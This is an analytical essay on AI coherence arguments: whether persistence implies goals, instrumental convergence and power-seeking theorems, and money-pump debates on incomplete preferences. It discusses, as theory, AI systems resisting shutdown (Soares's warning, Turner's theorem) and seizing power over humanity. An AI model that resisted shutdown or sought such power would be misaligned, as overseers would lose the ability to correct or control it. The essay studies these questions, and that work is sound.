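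Long tasks call for such behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose a task has 50 stages, with a 5% chance of an unforeseen problem at each. A system that gives up at the first problem will finish the task 8% of the time, while one that gets round nine problems in ten will finish it 78% of the time.

Soares considered the link almost a tautology, but several readers disagreed. Some argued that certain long tasks involve few surprises. An author can write a novel with foreshadowing by deciding on the ending, noting it down and planting hints. Other readers asked which part of a system does the wanting. A language model might suggest the next action while a simple program carries it out, and a person could give the model a new target at every stage, like a manager directing an employee who never thinks beyond the current day.

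One defender replied that the combined system still wants something in Soares's sense, and that Soares had claimed a correlation with wanting, not with hidden or uncontrollable wanting. This reply defends the claim but makes it less alarming, because a persistent system is much less dangerous if people can redirect it by typing a new instruction.

Persistence doesn't require complete preferences either. A machine could find a way around every obstacle to building a bridge even if its preferences didn't compare a bridge with a hospital.

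### What long tasks reveal about current systems

AI systems can now finish much longer tasks than they could when Soares wrote. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

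METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and did not regard its June 2026 figures as robust. The January table also predates a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Longer horizons support the claim about competence, although completing half the tasks is far from reliable. They are weak evidence about whether a model wants anything. The horizon depends on how long a task takes a person, not on how many obstacles the model overcomes, and a model may finish a day's work quickly because it already knows how. The evaluators also choose the target, so a success doesn't show whether the model would pursue anything after the task ended. A better test would block the model's route in various ways and then change the instruction, to see whether it kept returning to the old target.

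*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* looks at persistence more directly. It hypothesises that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and measures them with simple, automatically generated exercises. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a collection of software problems. The results are preliminary, and models that are better in general would tend to score higher on both. Even if adaptability does cause the success, a model can adapt well while pursuing a goal and still drop that goal an hour later.

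### From persistence to stable goals

A satellite navigation device is persistent but has no goal of its own. It routes around traffic jams, but drops its destination as soon as the driver enters a new one. Soares warned that a system good at overcoming obstacles would treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle. This follows only if the system keeps its target when people want to change it.

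Soares did not expect the target to be the one the designers intended. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. He thought an AI would similarly end up with a mix of goals that had correlated with success in training. The example shows that training for one result can produce desires for others, and that these desires can be many and local, with no single aim for the distant future.

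Ngo questioned whether an AI's goals would reach that far. Suppose someone wants a coffee and could raise the chance of getting one by 1% by ordering ten. They might refuse because they want to save money, but even if money didn't matter, they might never think of the goal as having coffee with the highest possible probability. They just want a coffee, and the goal applies only within the ordinary circumstances of getting one. Likewise, someone who wants to put a cup on a table and discovers that this requires world peace will give up. Ngo saw no reason why an AI could not have only goals of this kind, especially if it had no chance to seize resources while learning to solve problems.

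One reader compared a system that tries to prove a theorem by thinking about it with one that first seizes power and turns the galaxy into a supercomputer. The reader suggested that both may have the same goal and the second is just more of an agent. If so, small-scale goals might grow as systems improve. Ngo thought that goals learned on a small scale could generalise. Some people try to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never selected anyone for caring about that, and a company that wants an AI chief executive will try to train it to care about results years away. A capable system could therefore have small-scale goals, but commercial pressure may make them less likely.

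The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that selecting software for general power will tend to produce agents, unless the developers do something clever and costly to prevent it. He described an agent as a feedback loop between a learner and a planner. The planner gathers data and resources, which help it make better plans and so gather more. He thought that for a very wide range of aims, the best method is to build up knowledge, money and influence in this way and spend them on the aim at the end. He compared agents to cars, which are mostly machinery for moving, with a compartment for whatever they carry. An agent would be mostly machinery for gaining resources, with its aim stored safely until the end.

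Kokotajlo called this an empirical claim about our world and admitted that he had no proof or decisive study. The comparison with cars also fits poorly with the claim that goals are stable, because a car can easily change passengers. An agent has a reason to protect its aim, since it would do less for that aim if someone gave it a different one, but only if it already cares about the aim over the long run.

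*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), by the pseudonymous DragonGod, argues that fixed final goals are the wrong way to think about intelligent systems. DragonGod uses "strong coherence" to mean choosing actions to maximise the expected value of one unchanging utility function over states of the world. Humans and other mammals do not behave like this. Fear, play, friendship and love all helped their ancestors to reproduce, yet mammals seem to value them for themselves. DragonGod prefers shard theory, a proposal by Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner in which values are context-dependent influences on decisions, strengthened or weakened by rewards.

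DragonGod described the argument as low-confidence speculation. One commenter accepted most of it but expected the different influences to interfere with each other less over time. An agent could remove many of its inconsistencies this way without turning itself into a maximiser of one function, because doing so would go against what it already valued. Another reply was that agents with changeable values might still build machines with fixed goals, as humans may be about to. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated maximiser, because developers find such systems by search, not design. That is a better description of the present than of what much more capable designers could do.

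### What would count as evidence

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to goals in their second conversation. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI that had learned to solve many new kinds of problem would give weights to features of outcomes and to possible futures, and would roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. This goes well beyond persistence and is close to expected utility maximisation.

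Ngo asked for examples of surprising predictions that expected utility theory had already got right. He argued that a theory as deep as Yudkowsky took it to be should have produced some, and that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. Yudkowsky said that the theory's successful predictions seem too obvious to count, such as the prediction that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making it. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that everyone has already seen the results of both.

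Yudkowsky's example fits weaker theories equally well, since a person can pursue money persistently and still have preferential gaps elsewhere. Conflicting plans force an agent to divide its resources, but it could follow a rule for dividing them without having an exchange rate, as with the budget for literacy and longer lives.

### From stable goals to success

Even if a machine has stable goals for the distant future, it still has to work within physical limits. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise will extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Better planning can help the machine use those days well, but it can't make the forecast reliable for years.

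Rivals also limit an agent's ability to get what it wants. If ten equally capable machines want incompatible futures, at most one can get its first choice, and each has to overcome nine persistent opponents. They may fight and waste resources they all want, or agree on a compromise that none of them likes best. Each machine might still do as well as it could, given what the others did. In that sense it would get what it wants, even though none of them was aiming for the outcome.

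One reply is that a capable machine would first acquire enough power to overcome its rivals. This reply draws on the more general idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. The idea goes back to Omohundro, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it instrumental convergence.

### When an unknown agent will choose power

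In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states this idea mathematically. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. At each point, the agent can choose among a set of lotteries over these outcomes by choosing how to act from then on. The wider this set, the more power the agent has.

Tarsney represents ignorance of what the agent wants by drawing its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and could produce any utility function, though it will almost certainly not produce one that values every outcome equally. He then asks how the agent would choose between a more powerful position S and a less powerful position T, under four definitions of "more powerful".

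| S gives more power than T if... | At least as likely to choose S? | More likely to choose S? | Almost certain to choose S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S offers every lottery that T offers, and others too | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every lottery T offers lies strictly inside the range S offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S offers more than T once we relabel T's outcomes | Yes | No | No |
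| T's range lies strictly inside S's once we relabel T's outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row holds because extra options never lower the best expected utility available, and for some utility functions they raise it. The second is stronger because, whatever the agent values, S lets it move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. These definitions are very hard to satisfy, since most real choices add some possibilities and remove others.

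Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an unknown agent will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes, but suppose there are four. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice and receive each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals to say which position it will probably choose. The ranking of positions by power is incomplete even though the agents in the example have complete preferences.

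The theory is more predictive when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected utility maximiser would consider that position at least as good as any other, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. But if AI agents live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power will be risky and will close off other things they might want. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

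### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often combine:

- Goal Realization: certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

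Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A reviewer of Soares's post similarly argued that an AI could want a distant result and also want to act with integrity, and could choose integrity when the two conflict.

Thorstad accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that goals can generalise badly, but he doubts that this will make capable systems indifferent to humanity's fate. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the objection, but a conversation is a poor test of what a system would do over months of independent work.

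He then examines a theorem from 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who measure the power an agent has in a state *s* by

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*ₘₐₓ(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*ₘₐₓ(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent in a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it can occupy. An agent that can move to either of two other states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. An agent with 99 such states to choose from has a power of 0.99.

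Turner and colleagues prove that keeping more options open is best under at least as many ways of assigning rewards to states as keeping fewer. They infer that most agents that maximize such rewards would avoid shutdown, and conjecture that these agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that an agent might seek power, in the sense of keeping options open, to save whales.

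He also imagines a Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Since Dreamland can contain as many states as we like, the theorem implies that most agents would go there. If so, designers can easily make dangerous agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

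Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning his values among these outcomes would have him commit a crime, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. The same may be true of a machine that learned its values from reasonable training. This undermines the inference from the number of reassignments that lead to bad behavior to the likelihood of that behavior, but it does not show that training will succeed. Tarsney agrees that his theorems do not establish that real AI agents will have anything like random goals.

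His theorems also assume that the agent is an expected utility maximiser, although he is sceptical of the coherence argument for that assumption. The assumption matters if the agent could have preferential gaps. For example, one room might contain only the Fabergé egg and another both the egg and the wedding album, with the agent allowed to take one object. An expected utility maximiser never prefers the room with fewer options. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album might have no preference between the rooms, because in the second it might take the album, which it does not prefer to the egg.

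## 2022 to 2023: whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited

An agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album seems to lose nothing in a single choice between them, because whichever it takes, it doesn't prefer the other. But in 1997 Ruth Chang suggested a sequence of trades in which such an agent can end up with something worse than it started with, without ever choosing against its preferences. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) developed this into a full argument that rational preferences must be complete. Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that advanced AI systems could easily avoid this outcome while keeping their preferential gaps.

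### A pump that only sometimes works

Suppose the agent owns the egg (A). It strictly prefers A to A−, which is the same egg and one dollar less. It has a preferential gap between the album (B) and A, and another between B and A−. Someone explains the following two choices to the agent in advance.

1. At node 1, the agent either keeps A, which ends the matter, or gives A up and moves on to node 2.
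2. At node 2, it takes either B or A−.

The agent doesn't strictly prefer A to B, so it may move on to node 2. There it doesn't strictly prefer B to A−, so it may take A−. It has then paid a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free. This strategy is dominated, and the agent may follow it despite knowing about both choices from the start. An agent that was indifferent between A and B wouldn't take A− at node 2, because it would strictly prefer B.

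Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if the agent is irrational unless it goes along with the scheme at every step. This pump is non-forcing, because the agent can take A−, keep A or take B without being irrational. If it tossed a fair coin at each node, it would lose the dollar only a quarter of the time. The pump would work badly for a swindler, because he might end up having swapped an album for an egg.

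Circular preferences are much more dangerous, because an agent that has them can be exploited even if it looks ahead. Suppose an agent owns A and strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An exploiter first offers to go away for a small fee, which would leave the agent with A−. If the agent refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that too, he will offer C. The agent can predict that it would accept C, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B, and if the fee is small enough, the agent prefers A−. Looking ahead thus leads it to pay the fee, even though it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

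### Gustafsson's forcing version

Gustafsson argues that someone can force an agent with a gap in its preferences into a loss too. He begins by showing that moving on at node 1 of the first money pump is irrational.

1. Giving up A and then taking A− is an irrational sequence of choices, because the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free.
2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice.
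3. The choice at node 2 can't be the irrational one. The agent can no longer get A, and it doesn't prefer the only alternative, B, to A−.
4. So if the agent takes A− at node 2, its mistake was to move on at node 1.
5. Whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it actually does later. So moving on is a mistake even if the agent then takes B.

Step 3 relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. On this view, once the agent reaches node 2, the lost chance to keep A does not affect which choices are rational.

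A rational agent with preferential gaps must therefore be cautious, which means taking a sure thing if the alternative might leave it with a worse version of that thing and can't lead to anything it prefers. A cautious agent keeps the egg at node 1 and avoids the first pump, but an exploiter can take advantage of its caution. Suppose the agent owns the egg and knows that it will receive up to four offers. Losing a dollar or two would not give it a preference between the egg and the album.

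| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps the egg and pays $1 | It receives offer 2 |
| 2 | It keeps the egg and pays $2 | It receives offer 3 |
| 3 | It swaps the egg for the album | It receives offer 4 |
| 4 | It swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | It keeps the egg and pays nothing |

We can work backwards from the last offer. At offer 4, the agent might accept or refuse. If it refuses offer 3, it might therefore end up paying a dollar for the album, and it can't get anything it prefers to the free album. So a cautious agent accepts offer 3. This means its choice at offer 2 is between keeping the egg for $2 and getting the album, and it might choose either. If it refuses offer 1, it might end up paying $2, and it can't get anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So it accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar, although it could have kept the egg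 for free by refusing all four offers.

Gustafsson adds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into irrational behaviour in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He concludes that rationality requires completeness. The argument also depends on gaps being symmetrical, meaning that if a small loss on the egg doesn't close the gap, some small loss on the album won't either.

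One objection is that an agent with a fixed habit for settling such choices seems to run no risk by moving on if it is certain that it would take B at node 2. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumption about what the agent expects. The habit would block the argument only if breaking it at node 2 were irrational, and separability rules that out. The argument therefore depends mainly on separability.

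Gustafsson also answers the worry that nobody could form an opinion about every pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compares them. An agent can have such dispositions without storing a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This does not resolve cases where an agent compares the egg with the album and still ranks neither at least as high as the other, and Gustafsson counts only such cases as gaps.

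Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for the stronger versions of independence and for continuity use completeness as a premise, so they depend on whether this argument works.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley answers with a rule that an agent could follow: never choose an option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. At node 2 of the first pump, the agent has turned down A, so it can't take A− and takes B instead. Since it doesn't strictly prefer A− to B, the rule doesn't make it act against its preferences.

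The rule also makes the four offers harmless. An agent that has refused a free album will not then pay a dollar for one, so it can refuse offer 3 without risk. Nor will it pay $2 to keep the egg after refusing to pay $1. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the egg or the album for free. Neither is worse than the egg less a dollar, so the agent is not forced to pay.

John Wentworth had earlier suggested a simple rule that works less well. Under it, an agent with gaps in its preferences trades only when it strictly prefers the new thing to what it has. This protects the agent in the first pump, because it never gives up the egg. But suppose it can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap and misses the free dollar.

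Thornley proves that his own rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will receive, and it can predict its later choices and take them into account.

1. The agent knew what lay ahead, so at least one of Y and Z is not strictly worse than X. Otherwise it would have kept X.
2. Suppose the rule did require it to act against a strict preference. Then one of the two options, say Y, is strictly worse than X, so the rule excludes Y, and the agent must take Z even though it strictly prefers Y to Z.
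3. X is strictly better than Y, and Y is strictly better than Z. By transitivity, X is strictly better than Z.
4. Y and Z are then both strictly worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning extends to trees with more outcomes.

The agent can still lose money if, contrary to the assumption, it doesn't know every offer in advance. Suppose it gives up the egg because it expects to get the album, and the seller then withdraws the album and offers a choice between the egg less $1 and the egg less $2. The rule forbids both, but the agent has to take one. Thornley thinks such a loss comes from the agent's ignorance, so it is no evidence that anything is wrong with its preferences. That is a fair answer to the question of whether gaps are irrational, but it is less helpful for predicting real systems, which will rarely know every offer in advance. Thornley later wrote that he had become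 less convinced that the assumption was reasonable when predicting how advanced AI will behave.

### Should it matter what the agent could have had?

Gustafsson had already considered a rule like Thornley's, which he calls the Conservative Approach, under which an agent that has adopted a plan follows it unless it prefers not to. He also examines five other ways of sticking to a plan. Some would have the agent choose against its preferences, and others would have it change its preferences or lose the ability to deviate. The Conservative Approach has none of these drawbacks, and Gustafsson accepts that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it.

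Gustafsson doesn't think rationality requires an agent to stick to its plan. Suppose an agent planned to refuse all four offers and has reached the last one. When it made the plan, it had a reason not to pay a dollar for the album, because it could have got the album for free at offer 3. Now it can only take the egg for free or pay a dollar for the album, and it prefers neither option to the other. Gustafsson can't see what would be irrational about the agent changing its mind.

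When he put this objection to Thornley in an online discussion, he added that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences. He also didn't see why separability should be less plausible for machines than for anyone else.

Thornley replied that he and Gustafsson were arguing for different conclusions. Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents must have complete preferences. The coherence argument is a prediction that advanced AI systems will have them, so it needs a predictive version of separability, the claim that what an advanced system chooses will never depend on parts of the tree it can no longer reach. Thornley granted that an agent at node 2 might have no reason to reject A−. He needed only that it might reject A− anyway, and he thought this likely enough, since the agent gives up nothing by doing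 so and protects itself from loss. He also pointed out that most people let past events influence their choices, and that AI systems may be better than people at remembering what they have turned down. Gustafsson answered that many people may be irrational, and that his objection had nothing to do with memory.

Thornley has the stronger argument about prediction. Engineers could build a system that keeps a list of the offers it has refused and consults it. Gustafsson's remark that complete preferences also avoid money pumps supports Thornley's case. If agents with complete preferences and agents with incomplete ones can both avoid dominated strategies, we can't infer from a system's avoiding them whether its preferences are complete. But Thornley hasn't shown that advanced systems will follow his rule. A system that had gaps in its preferences and ignored its past would still be vulnerable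 to the first money pump, and training that punished its losses might give it either a rule like his or complete preferences.

### An attempt to rebuild the theorem

Thornley claimed more broadly that no existing theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. Some readers complained that he was quibbling about the word "theorem", since every theorem has assumptions. He answered that the label didn't matter, because the claim that agents face this choice was false whatever people called it.

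Eliezer Yudkowsky replied by offering to construct such a theorem on the spot. Abraham Wald's Complete Class theorem assumes a numerical value for every outcome, and so presupposes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky proposed to use money pumps to justify both properties. For transitivity, he would charge an agent with circular preferences a penny for each trade around the circle. For completeness, he would take any two goods that the agent couldn't compare and swap them in whichever direction helped drain its money. He expected the agent not to object, because it had no preference either way.

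But an agent that follows Thornley's rule may let Yudkowsky swap its egg for an album, and will then refuse to pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg.

The circle of trades also proves less than Yudkowsky needs, because avoiding circular preferences is a weaker requirement than transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity even though its preferences aren't circular.

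Another reader proposed a way to pump money out of this agent. The agent first chooses between A and C, and since it has a preferential gap between them, it will sometimes take C. It is then offered the chance to pay a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A and two pennies fewer than if it had taken A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see that taking C leads to A minus two pennies, and so would take A.

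The reader then changed the example so that taking A at the start costs a penny. The agent still takes A, since losing one penny is better than losing two. But if the exploiter cancelled the later trades and made A free, the agent would sometimes take C, so it seems to be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley agreed that this was strange and was inclined to call it irrational. It isn't a dominated strategy, though, because the agent never ends up with something strictly worse than another available outcome. He also accepted that the original money pump works if the agent doesn't know what offers are coming, so there may after all be some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences.

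This would not remove the preferential gap between the egg and the album, since the preferences in the first money pump are already transitive but still incomplete.

Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated. Without one, he thought, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which is never dominated because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an agent, as powerful as anyone likes, that strictly prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Wald's proof fails for this agent at the first step, which represents each policy as a list of numbers, one for each set of circumstances. The proof treats each list as a point in space and derives the agent's probabilities from a flat surface that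 separates this point from all the better ones. It can't do this without complete preferences, because there are no numbers to define the point.

Another reply was that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. But an agent with a preferential gap between an apple and a banana doesn't have to do that. It can trade its apple for a banana and $10,000. If it refuses to trade the apple for a banana and $1, it still has the apple, so it hasn't passed up free money.

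Yudkowsky's demand was reasonable in one respect, because Thornley had described a set of preferences but not a working system that does something useful while its preferences stay incomplete.

### Petersen's rule for whole plans

Taken literally, Thornley's rule has a loophole. Consider again the agent that can swap its egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Suppose it expects to keep the album if it makes the first swap. It then sees the first choice as one between the egg and the album, so it may keep the egg. The rule allows this because the agent has not turned anything down yet, even though it could have had the egg plus a dollar. The rule prevents anyone from forcing the agent into a loss, but it doesn't prevent every loss, because it depends only on what the agent has already turned down.

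Later in 2023 Sami Petersen proposed a rule called dynamic strong maximality, which applies to whole plans. In outline, it works as follows.

1. At the start, the agent considers every plan available to it, and discards any plan to which it strictly prefers another.
2. It picks one of the remaining plans, in any way it likes.
3. At each later node, it considers only the choices that are consistent with its plan so far.

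In the first pump, the agent has three plans, which lead to A, B and A−. It discards the plan that leads to A− and follows either of the others. In the free-dollar example, it discards the plan of keeping only the egg, so it ends up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar.

Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule will not pursue a dominated strategy, whatever decision tree it faces. The agent gets what its plan offered, and at the start it preferred no available plan to that one. It also will not regret the plan partway through. If it strictly preferred another way of continuing, a plan with that continuation would have been strictly better from the start, and the agent would have rejected the plan it chose. When chance events are involved, this last step uses the independence axiom, because it assumes that improving one branch of a plan improves the whole plan.

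The result holds however many choices or options the tree contains. Petersen also extended it to agents that are badly wrong about what lies ahead, for example because they assign zero probability to something that then happens. Such an agent can make poor decisions, but these result from its mistaken beliefs, and an agent with complete preferences would go wrong in the same kinds of situation.

Like Thornley's rule, Petersen's gives up separability, since the agent's choice at a node depends on the plan it followed to get there. Gustafsson's objection therefore applies to both. Petersen's theorem does establish that avoiding dominated strategies is mathematically compatible with having incomplete preferences.

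### Does the agent end up acting as if it had no gaps?

A reader raised a subtler objection to Thornley. After the agent has given up the egg and taken the album, it will refuse the egg less a dollar, and the reader asked whether this is the same as preferring the album to the egg less a dollar. If the agent keeps making such choices, it might eventually behave exactly like an expected utility maximiser. This narrowing of later choices by earlier ones is called trammelling. Thornley accepted that it could happen, but only once the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

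In the meantime, an observer could detect the gap by sweetening one of the options. Suppose the agent chooses the egg over the album, then agrees to trade the egg for the album, and then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. The refusal reveals a gap and is consistent with Thornley's rule, because the album isn't strictly worse than anything the agent has turned down.

Without chance events, trammelling under Petersen's rule is mild. Every maximal outcome is available at the start, and the rule only prevents the agent from ending up with something strictly worse than it could have had.

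Chance makes the narrowing more severe. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two choices an agent will face, and two utility functions represent the agent's preferences. Each pair of numbers gives an option's scores on the two functions.

| Coin | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Tails | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |

The agent has a gap between the two options in each row, so it could take either one if it faced that choice alone. But before the toss it has four plans to choose from.

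| Plan | Average scores |
|---|---|
| First option either way | (2.5, 0) |
| First if heads, second if tails | (2, 2) |
| Second if heads, first if tails | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Second option either way | (0, 2.5) |

The agent strictly prefers (2, 2) to (0.5, 0.5), so it discards the third plan. This means that if it intends to take the second option on heads, it must take the second option on tails too. Each remaining plan is also what some expected utility maximiser would do. If we merge the two functions into one, the first plan is best when the weight on the first function is above 0.8, the second when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the fourth when it is below 0.2.

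Adding branches with different exchange rates tends to narrow the range of weights that fit a given plan. An agent that planned its entire future this way could look very much like a maximiser of one utility function. One reader conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and then maximised that function throughout. Thornley thought this roughly matched an existing theorem.

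Trammelling therefore gives some support to modelling advanced agents as expected utility maximisers, but the model is less useful than it looks because the agent's preferences don't determine which function the die will pick. Two agents with identical preferences can behave quite differently, and the same agent might end up with another function in its next game.

Petersen's results show that trammelling is limited in agents that can't foresee everything. Such an agent can't plan for an offer it never imagined, so it may still have a gap in its preferences when the offer arrives. Wentworth had objected that using small decision trees in these arguments implicitly assumes most trades will never happen, and that the examples would matter less in a larger world with many more trades available. Petersen replied that his results made no assumption about the size of the tree. This answers the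 objection for dominated strategies, but it is less reassuring about trammelling, because an agent that foresees many different trades has more opportunities to discover that two of its choices are inconsistent. Whether an agent would go further and deliberately settle its exchange rates, by contract or by rewriting itself, is a separate question.

### Bales on why avoiding exploitation is not enough

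Thornley and Petersen defend agents that have gaps in their preferences and avoid exploitation. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) also attacks the coherence argument and reaches a similar conclusion, but without relying on gaps. He suspects, without arguing for it, that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI systems behave. He divides the coherence argument into three claims and rejects each of them.

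The first claim is that an agent is exploitable if it breaks any of the four axioms of expected utility theory. This is unsupported for continuity. Suppose an agent won't accept even a tiny risk of disaster to get something slightly better. It would pay a penny to remove a risk of disaster whether that risk was 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. Someone could charge it a fixed price for a minuscule reduction in risk, but the agent would still get a little extra safety for its penny. Bales thinks an advanced system might well behave like this. For example, it might assign infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering, and so pay to avoid any chance of it. A swindler who promised to prevent such suffering for £100 might still fail, since the system would consider whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

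The second claim is that advanced AI will not be exploitable. The argument is that developers will put enormous effort into making systems competent, less competent systems will fail in the market, and AI will help to improve its successors. Bales accepts that these pressures will make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise have been, but he doubts that they will make them completely immune, because the benefits of complete immunity are smaller, and the drawbacks larger, than they seem.

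A weakness in an agent's preferences does harm only if it leads to losses in practice. To exploit it deliberately, someone must know about it, want to take advantage of it and be able to do so. If the weakness concerns a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs some of that mineral. People usually take advantage of one another by lying, making threats or knowing more, and an agent that satisfies every axiom can still fall for a fraud. Democracies often do well against other states, even though successive governments with different preferences can bring a country back to a policy it had abandoned, much as majority votes can on a company board.

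The drawbacks include the computing power that exact maximisation would need and the effort diverted from more useful abilities. Another drawback arises when one AI system designs the next. Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives its successor the same preferences except that the successor prefers A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C. The designer, which prefers C to A, would see this as paying to make things worse.

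Closing preferential gaps has drawbacks too. A participant in the discussion with Thornley suggested that an agent might have to think a hundred times as long to close some of its gaps properly. Closing them arbitrarily would save that effort, but it can be worse than leaving them open. Suppose the agent prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, then arbitrarily decides to prefer the egg less a dollar to the album, and the album to the egg. Its preferences now run in a circle, and anyone who knows this can force it to pay.

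Third, Bales disputes the claim that knowing that a system maximises expected utility would tell us something useful. He relies on Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can use the model to predict behaviour only if we already know roughly what kind of utility function the system has.

Bales suggests several weaker alternatives to the original argument. Theorists could drop continuity, since mathematicians have models of agents that violate it, including some that also violate completeness. But these models rule out less behaviour, so they may also predict less. Theorists could instead keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and bear in mind that they have not justified it. They could also replace the claim about immunity with the claim that pressure to be competent pushes AI systems towards maximising expected utility, particularly in situations that they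 often meet and in which people are likely to take advantage of them. To make predictions, theorists would combine this claim with evidence about the system's goals, perhaps from studying how current training methods shape them, or from reasons to expect simple utility functions.

The claim about direction is the most persuasive of these, and it is compatible with many gaps in a system's preferences. A trading system that deals with people all day would face pressure to have consistent preferences about money, but much less pressure to decide how an egg compares with an album if nobody ever offers it either. Bales suspects that the choice of formal model may matter less than whether a system pursues goals and which ones, though he would still use expected utility theory as one model among several.

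## 2023: whether an agent would complete its own preferences

Thornley's and Petersen's rules allow an agent to keep its preferential gaps without following a dominated strategy, but the agent could still close them if it gained by doing so. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that a system with gaps could be efficient enough that nobody could exploit it. In 2023 he revised his view and argued that such a system would have a reason to complete its preferences.

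### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's 2019 example is an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. It has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom, and won't swap either for the other. No series of swaps can bring the agent back to a pizza it has traded away, because it accepts only swaps that it strictly prefers.

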